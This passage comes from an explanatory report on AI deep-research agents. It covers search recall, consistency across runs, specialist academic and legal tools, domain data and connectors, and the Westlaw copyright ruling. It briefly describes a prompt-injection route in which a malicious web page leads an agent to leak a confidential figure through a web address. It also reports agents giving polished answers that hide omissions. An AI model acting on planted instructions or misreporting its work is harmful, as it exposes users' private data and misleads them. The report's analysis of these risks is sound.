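One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer of air. This sentence would have passed a citation check because several of the articles also describe the plume that way. However, the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Correcting the error requires knowing that the later articles misused the term, which was one of the main points of the human review.

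The tools did better at proposing future research. Codex and Claude Code independently suggested several of the human review's recommendations, such as calculating where the air comes from and studying plumes that produce no storms. However, the published review may have been in the models' training data.

A smaller experiment suggests that vagueness is a common problem. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), Claude rated a set of papers for relevance and wrote a 1,500-word review of the best ones. The review seemed competent at first, but it discussed the papers in very general terms. A second version had the same problem even though people had chosen the papers, so better selection was not enough to fix it.

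### Specialist tools and library searches

Academic search tools such as Elicit, Undermind and Consensus search collections of papers instead of the whole web. A comparison by the EPPI Centre, a London research centre for systematic reviews, lists more than 138 million papers among Elicit's sources. Undermind reads hundreds or thousands of papers per search and follows the citations between them, which can uncover relevant papers that contain none of the words in the query. For example, if six relevant papers all cite the same older article, that article is probably relevant too.

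These products are becoming harder to distinguish from general agents. In *From Fixed Search Workflows to Agentic Academic Search* (2026), the librarian Aaron Tay explains that the first generation, including Undermind and Consensus, ran every query through a fixed series of steps. The language model mainly interpreted the query and formatted the output. Tay thinks these tools may now be moving towards agents that choose their own steps.

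Tay's guide for researchers, *Lost in the AI Search Maze?* (2026), says that Consensus and Undermind usually rank results by relevance better than other tools, but may have less access. Tay is an experienced user who doesn't sell these products, but this is a judgement, not a measurement of recall. The EPPI Centre's comparison covers features and prices, not accuracy. It is therefore still unknown how well Elicit and Undermind would do against a complete expert list.

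The calcium study included one specialist agent, Edison, and the study's researchers had no stake in it. Edison found 29.5% of the 19 articles on average, compared with 53.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.9% for GPT-5.5. It invented no citations and wrote the longest reports, at about 10,000 words. Of the real papers it cited, 91% were free to read, compared with 63% for all seven agents together. If Edison mostly searches free papers, that could explain its low recall on literature from before 2005. The result covers one narrow topic and may not apply to newer fields.

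An agent can find many more articles than a single library database but fewer than a careful person who searches several sources. A manual search of Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies found the 102 Spanish plume articles. No agent found all of them, even with a library login. Codex found 42 without a login, while Web of Science alone returned only 11 results. The comparison favours the manual search, because the list of 102 could not include any article that the original reviewers missed.

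### OpenScholar

OpenScholar, developed by the non-profit research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington, is the best-known specialist system with a public design. It combines a language model trained for scientific synthesis with a search over the full text of 45 million open-access papers, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). Ai2 has released the model, the index and the data. The work led to the report writer in Ai2's research assistant, Asta, and to DR Tulu, an agent that searches in several steps.

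Experts found OpenScholar's answers more helpful than those written by other experts around 50% to 70% of the time, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2026). At 50%, if there were no ties, the system would be level with the experts. This is an impressive result, but a reader may find a longer, better organised answer more helpful without knowing that it omits a key paper. OpenScholar's developers ran the comparison themselves, and they emphasise that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

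Every paper in the system's corpus is real and readable in full, which makes invented references easier to avoid. But the system can't cite the text of paywalled articles, which could exclude most of the literature in fields such as chemical engineering, where few articles are free.

OpenScholar's very low scores in DeepScholar-Bench, an outside test, are weak evidence of how well the actual product performs. It covered 0.8% of the important references, and the judge gave its sources a relevance score of only 1.7%. Patel and colleagues had replaced its model with Llama 4 and let it search only through the interface of the preprint archive arXiv, rather than its own corpus. They were also comparing it with a system they had built themselves.

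### Asking the same question twice

An agent's search results can vary a lot between runs, whereas a library database search normally returns the same papers when repeated the next day. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the best average in the calcium study, found between 7 and 14 of the 19 articles in its five runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 1 and 7. GPT-5.5 was much steadier, typically finding 7 or 8, though it may not have found the same ones each time.

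Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent an identical question about cybersecurity ten times. They compared every pair of reports with the Jaccard index:

J = number of items in both reports / number of items in either report

The median overlap between two reports was just over 0.01 for the web addresses they cited. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports would share only one or two. For names, such as companies and hacking groups, the median overlap was 0.12, so two typical reports with 162 names each would share about 35. The agent was most consistent about countries and hacking groups, which have relatively few well-known examples, and least consistent about products and techniques. After ten runs, new names were still appearing at nearly the same rate.

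The overlap between citations is probably higher for scientific papers. Many websites report the same security incident, and two URLs can lead to the same document, whereas a narrow scientific question may have only a few dozen relevant papers. The experiment also covers only one question and one product. Still, a researcher who reports a search done by an agent can't expect others to reproduce it from the prompt alone, and should save the full list of papers the agent found.

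The variation can also help a researcher estimate what is missing. Suppose two runs find n₁ and n₂ relevant papers, of which m appear in both. If the runs were independent and every paper were equally easy to find, the total number of relevant papers would be roughly

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Two runs that each find 40 papers and have 20 in common would suggest a total of 80. Together they have found 60, so about 20 are still missing. The true number is likely to be higher, because both runs tend to find the same prominent papers and neither can find articles the agent cannot access. Using different tools should help more than repeating one. In the Spanish plume test, the best tool without a controlled login found 42 articles, while all five together found 57 and missed 45.

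## What domain data adds

Specialist data usually improves an agent's research, but how the agent searches the data can matter as much as having it. A stronger model that uses only the open web can also make up much of the difference. Whether agents need specialist data more than better models is hard to test because most systems with specialist data also have special search methods.

Developers supply domain data in four ways:

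| Method | How the data reaches the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | The agent queries a live database or file store | A law firm's document system |
| Local index | A developer copies specialist documents into a searchable collection | OpenScholar's 45 million papers |
| Structured knowledge | The agent follows recorded links, such as from a drug to the diseases it treats | DeepEvidence |
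| Training on domain tasks | A developer trains the model on questions from the field | DeepMed, DR Tulu 2 |

In the formula r = f(q, D), connectors, indexes and structured knowledge change D, the evidence an agent can collect, while training changes the model f, which may still use ordinary web search.

### A connector call, step by step

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and that OpenAI and Google later adopted. The owner of a database puts a small program called an MCP server in front of it. Any harness that supports the protocol can then use the database without custom code.

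Suppose an analyst at a bus company wants to know how passenger numbers changed in the Harbour district. The answer is in the company's private passenger counts.

1. The analyst signs in. The login service gives the harness an access token, a digital pass that covers only what the analyst may read.
2. The harness asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, description and permitted inputs, and the harness shows this list to the model.
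3. The model writes a call that names a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The harness may ask the analyst to approve the call. It then attaches the token, which the model doesn't need to see, and sends the call to the server.
5. The server checks the analyst's permissions, turns the call into a database query and runs it.
6. The server returns the result, and the harness adds it to the model's history.

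The model's call and the server's result might look like this:

```
{"name": "count_trips",
 "arguments": {"district": "Harbour", "years": [2024, 2025]}}

{"2024": 350000, "2025": 399000}
```

The agent can now report a 14% increase. It receives only these two numbers, not the table behind them. If some of the counters were broken for part of 2024, the agent can't detect this unless the server reports it. If the analyst has permission to see only half of the routes, the server might return a total for those routes without indicating that it is partial, and the agent would report it as the total for the district.

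Private data also creates a security risk. Instructions on a malicious web page could lead an agent to put a confidential figure into a web address and open it, which would send the figure to the page's owner. To guard against this, Anthropic restricts which addresses its fetch tool may open.

A good connector does more than pass on queries. *DeepEvidence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a biomedical agent with tools for 17 databases. One layer of code handles logins, rate limits and errors. A second layer gives the agent a table and a short text summary, and can save the full results to a file so that they don't fill the model's history. A single search for a gene queries several databases at once and matches their different identifiers.

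### Stored law and live search in LawCompass

A local index gives the developer more control than a connector, but someone has to keep it up to date. *LawCompass* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese legal research system that stores 220,000 statutory provisions from the data provider Lawyee and 100,000 court cases from China Judgements Online. It adds live web search to cover recent changes.

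For a deep research request, a planning agent divides the question into three to five subtasks and marks each one for the legal collections, the web or both. Other agents work on the subtasks in parallel, and a final agent combines their findings into a report. Legal searches use both the user's own words and a language model's rewrite of them in legal terms. The system looks for matching words and similar meaning, then ranks the results by legal authority where the data records it. Readers can click a citation to see the original text and details such as whether a law is still valid.

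This design addresses a weakness of the legal tools of 2024, which could retrieve a passage that resembled the question but had little or no authority. The evidence that it works is weak. Two people with legal backgrounds judged the top five passages for each of 20 queries and found 79% relevant, compared with 76% when the system searched only with the user's own words, a difference of about three passages. Users rated the value of the deep research mode at 4.4 out of 5. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a version without the stored laws and cases, so their study can't show what those add.

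### The same agent with different data

The Spanish plume test is the best evidence that access matters, since both coding agents found far more articles with a library login than without one. The legal comparisons are weaker evidence. In *LegalCiteTrust*, a case database gave one model's reports more support but didn't make their citations more trustworthy. In Vals AI's study, the specialist products with better sources also differed from ChatGPT in ways other than their data.

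*SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares web search with a local index of scientific papers. In half of its 1,200 questions, the agent has to identify a paper from details such as its number of authors, its figures and the references it shares with another paper. The other half ask for relevant literature on a topic, and the score is the share of the listed papers that the agent finds, with the two most relevant counting double.

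The researchers used DR Tulu, Ai2's small open research agent, and replaced its web search with a search of up to 50,000 papers in the relevant field. They also varied the search method and the number of results per search:

| Agent and search tool | Identified the paper | Found the relevant literature |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, web search | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| DR Tulu, local index, BM25, 10 results | 81.2% | 30.7% |
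| DR Tulu, local index, gte-Qwen, 10 results | 63.0% | 33.0% |
| DR Tulu, local index, ReasonIR, 10 results | 49.3% | 26.2% |
| DR Tulu, local index, ReasonIR, 5 results | 38.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5, web search | 71.7% | 26.3% |

(The paper gives DR Tulu's average with web search as 42.0%, but its scores in the four fields average 47.0%.)

DR Tulu identified a share of the papers 34 percentage points higher with the best local search than with web search. However, the local index contained only open-access papers, so it gave the agent no access to closed material. The collection was also much smaller than the web and always contained the answer, whereas a real specialist database may not.

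The search method mattered at least as much as the collection. When DR Tulu searched the collection with ReasonIR and five results per search, it scored lower than it did on the web, and more than 40 points lower than with BM25 and ten results. DR Tulu tends to write strings of keywords, which suit BM25 better than ReasonIR or gte-Qwen because those two compare texts by meaning. On BrowseComp-Plus, ReasonIR and gte-Qwen did better than BM25. A company that buys a specialist collection could get very little from it if the search tool doesn't suit the agent's queries.

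*AgentIR* (2026) presents a search model for agents. The model uses both the agent's query and the reasoning the agent writes before each query. On BrowseComp-Plus, it improved accuracy by 18 percentage points over strong conventional search models, without adding any documents.

A better model also helped. GPT-5 with ordinary web search identified 71.7% of the papers, which closes about 25 of the 34 points between DR Tulu's web and local results. A paper counted as found if it appeared anywhere in the answer or its citations, so DR Tulu had more chances to find each one, with about 37 references per answer to GPT-5's seven. For lists of relevant literature, the small agent with a good local index still did better than GPT-5 on the web.

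### Linked records and exact queries

A knowledge graph stores things such as genes, drugs and diseases, and the relations between them. An agent can start from a disease, find the drugs that treat it, then find trials of those drugs and papers that cite the trials. In DeepEvidence, one sub-agent searches broadly across many databases and another follows promising links in depth. The system records what it finds in its own graph, with a source for every link.

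Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could find new trials for out-of-date medical reviews. They took Cochrane reviews whose conclusions changed after an update and gave each agent the review's question and criteria, usually with the list of studies in the older version. The agent then proposed up to 30 trials to add. The right answers were the studies that appear only in the updated version.

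| System | Reviews with at least one new trial found | New trials found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEvidence | 90% | 44.1% |
| Biomni | 50% | 30.2% |
| ToolUniverse | 15% | 5.1% |
| Language models with PubMed search | 10% | 2.7% |

DeepEvidence found at least one new trial for 90% of the reviews, but it missed more than half of the new trials overall. It can therefore show that a review needs updating, but it can't yet do the update alone.

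Access to databases explains only part of DeepEvidence's lead. Biomni and ToolUniverse also ran on GPT-5 and could query many biomedical databases, yet ToolUniverse did barely better than a PubMed search. According to Wang and colleagues, both systems tended to make only a few searches before answering, and they sometimes picked irrelevant tools because they had so many to choose from. DeepEvidence's instructions require it to plan, search in several rounds and review the evidence before stopping.

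The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests the test included only about 20 reviews. An agent that follows citations might have found the updated review, whose reference list contains the answers. DeepEvidence's developers also ran the test themselves, as DeepER-Med's developers did with theirs.

DeepEvidence had a clearer lead on some other tests, such as choosing drug targets, where it was right in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for Biomni. But a program had worked out the test's correct answers from KEGG, a database of biological pathways that DeepEvidence can query. The test therefore measured how well an agent can recover what KEGG implies, which is useful but easier than finding a target that works in patients.

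*SpecMind* (2026), a system for questions about radio spectrum, isolates the value of structure better. It normally answers questions about licences by writing SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Replacing this with a plain text search, while keeping GPT-5.2 as the model, cut success on licence questions from 100% to 17.2%. A text search returns only a few records that resemble the question, whereas SQL can filter and count all of them, which is necessary to work out, for example, how many licences expire next year. Replacing the specialised search for regulations, which are ordinary text, made much less difference.

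### Training on domain tasks

Training can teach a model facts about a field or how to search and reason in it. In *DEEPMED*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on medical questions but gave it only generic tools for searching the web and reading pages. They argue that general research agents often cannot use the medical evidence they find, because a diagnosis requires weighing evidence as well as finding it.

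Their training questions chain several medical facts together and hide the names. One describes a childhood cancer and its more aggressive form through statistics, then asks for the exact genetic rearrangement that causes it. The researchers also trained a version on general questions of the same kind, so it is possible to see how much the medical content added. These are the averages over seven medical tests:

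| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 59.7% |
| Trained to search with general questions | 65.5% |
| Trained to search with medical questions | 67.1% |
| Medical questions, then practice on hard medical exam questions | 69.5% |

General search training accounts for 5.8 points of the total gain, some of which probably comes simply from being able to search. Training on medical questions added 1.5 points on average, with gains of 0.6 to 2.5 points on individual tests, and slightly reduced the number of turns the model needed on every test. The final stage added 2.5 points, but there was no equivalent stage with general data for comparison, so the medical content may not be the cause.

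DeepMed's results come from exam-style questions with definite answers, not long reports, but they show that a medical agent can get a lot from the open web. More than half of the pages DeepMed opened during training were medical literature or clinical reference works. On the hardest test, the general agent Tongyi DeepResearch, whose model is about twice the size, still scored slightly higher than DeepMed (28.2% against 26.8%).

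Training an agent on the live web is slow and expensive, because it may make more than 100 searches for one task. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues replaced the web with simulated search environments for general questions, financial filings and scientific literature. For each environment, a research agent explores a collection of documents from a set of starting points, then writes questions and grading criteria. A program predicts what the model in training will search for, downloads matching web pages once and stores them for the model to practise on.

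Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on December 1, 2026, reports search fees of $17.52 for training in simulation, compared with $4,548 for training on the live web. Average accuracy on the live web rose from 27.5% to 38.2% with training in simulation, and to 35.4% with training on the live web.

The finished model has 4 billion parameters. It averages 49.3% across ten benchmarks, almost ten points more than the best earlier open research agent and within a point of a general model nearly 100 times its size. It scores 57.8% on FinSearchComp, a finance benchmark, and 39.0% on a set of scientific research tasks.

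Two findings suggest that these results came mainly from the model learning to search, rather than from the finance and science documents themselves. Training on science and finance also improved its scores on tasks outside those fields. And a model trained with a weaker search engine searched more persistently and did better on the live web than one trained with a stronger engine. Domain collections were still useful as a source of varied, realistic tasks. Ai2 reports that as few as 100 questions improved performance on a new kind of research task.

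Other small models show a similar pattern. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter agent trained using local copies of Wikipedia and OpenScholar's papers. On one test of scientific questions, it beat both GPT-5 with search and OpenAI's deep research agent. Only Ai2's ScholarQA, which runs Claude Sonnet through a fixed series of steps, scored higher. Good training and a good procedure both worked on this test, and both needed only data that the larger models could have found elsewhere.

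Training on database tasks can help a model answer database questions. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), adding training tasks built from SQL databases raised the share of questions the model got right at least once in eight attempts from 54.2% to 59.2%. Most of the gain came from one part of the test, where the share rose from 52.5% to 65.0%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 questions, so the whole gain would be six questions.

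### Finance and company files

Financial research needs exact figures, and a small early mistake can ruin the answer. An analyst comparing two companies' debts has to choose a formula, collect the right numbers from their filings, convert them to the same units and period, and combine them. *FinDeepIndicator* (2026) points out that most tests of deep research agents cover general subjects or grade only the final report, so they don't examine these steps. DR Tulu 2's finance score doesn't isolate the value of financial data, because the model also trained on general and scientific tasks.

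An agent can't learn what a firm's unpublished contracts require by searching the web, so it needs access to the firm's own files. But the Treasury Bulletin test suggests that access to domain data alone is not enough, since agents with the complete archive still got many of the questions wrong.

Errors are also harder to notice in private data. *Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks for the main complaints in a collection of product reviews. The agent returns a polished paragraph that mentions only minor complaints. It has looked at the star ratings and ignored the written reviews, but the answer doesn't show this. Carnot shows the user a plan before it starts, and the user can inspect and correct each step. The analyst can then change the faulty filter without repeating the earlier work. The paper presents a demonstration and doesn't measure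 how much more accurate the answers become.

Outsiders usually can't check such reports because they can't open the sources. Companies also have good reasons not to publish their files as a benchmark, so public evidence on how well agents handle private data will probably remain scarce. A company can find out more by testing an agent on questions its staff have already answered.

### Old collections and better models

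Relying too much on closed collections can make an agent worse. They go out of date, which is probably why specialist legal products did worse than ChatGPT on the newest questions. Web search can add newer material, but it can also draw a model away from better sources, as in *LegalCiteTrust*. A developer has to decide which source to prefer when the collection and the web both contain an answer. LawCompass does this by ranking sources by legal authority.

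A collection can also be too narrow, as OpenScholar's is in fields with few open-access papers. DeepEvidence works with well-maintained public databases, and its developers expect more trouble with private ones, which may have missing values and inconsistent structures. An agent that searches only one of these collections might conclude from an empty result that no evidence exists.

Better models make better use of the same data. On Legal Research Bench, where every agent has the same case-law database, newer models raised the best score by about 13 points within months. Access to data still matters, because a model can't cite a case that none of its tools can reach.

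### Who controls the data

The owners of specialist collections can refuse access, charge for it or keep the data for their own products. Some customers already have the necessary rights, as the researchers in Manchester did through their university. Other customers depend on agreements between AI companies and data owners. In 2025, OpenAI connected its deep research agent to file stores such as Google Drive and SharePoint. Anthropic added connectors for financial data from companies including FactSet and S&P Global, and for scientific sources including PubMed and the publisher Wiley. LexisNexis agreed to make its US case law and citator available through the legal AI company Harvey. A connector doesn't necessarily include the data, and many customers still need a separate subscription.

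ROSS Intelligence, a legal search startup, wanted to train a competing search tool on content from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, and ROSS got around the refusal through a company called LegalEase. The dispute concerned Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries by the company's editors of the points of law in a decision. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises and belongs to a detailed index of legal topics. In 2025, a federal judge ruled that copyright protected at least 2,243 of the headnotes ROSS had copied.

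The Third Circuit, a US appeals court, upheld the judgment on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with Westlaw.

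Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect the ruling's reach to be tested almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) sides with copyright owners and argues that the reasoning threatens AI developers more widely. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. This objection has some force for headnotes, since there are few accurate ways to state a narrow point of law in a sentence or two.

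The ruling has little direct effect on an agent that queries Westlaw through a customer's subscription, because that agent isn't copying headnotes to train a competitor. The subscription contract determines what it may do. The ruling also binds only the federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands.

It matters more to developers who want to build their own legal database. Court decisions are free to copy, and CourtListener already offers millions of them. But editors spent many years writing the headnotes and topic index that make Westlaw easy to search, and a developer without a licence now has good reason to create its own.
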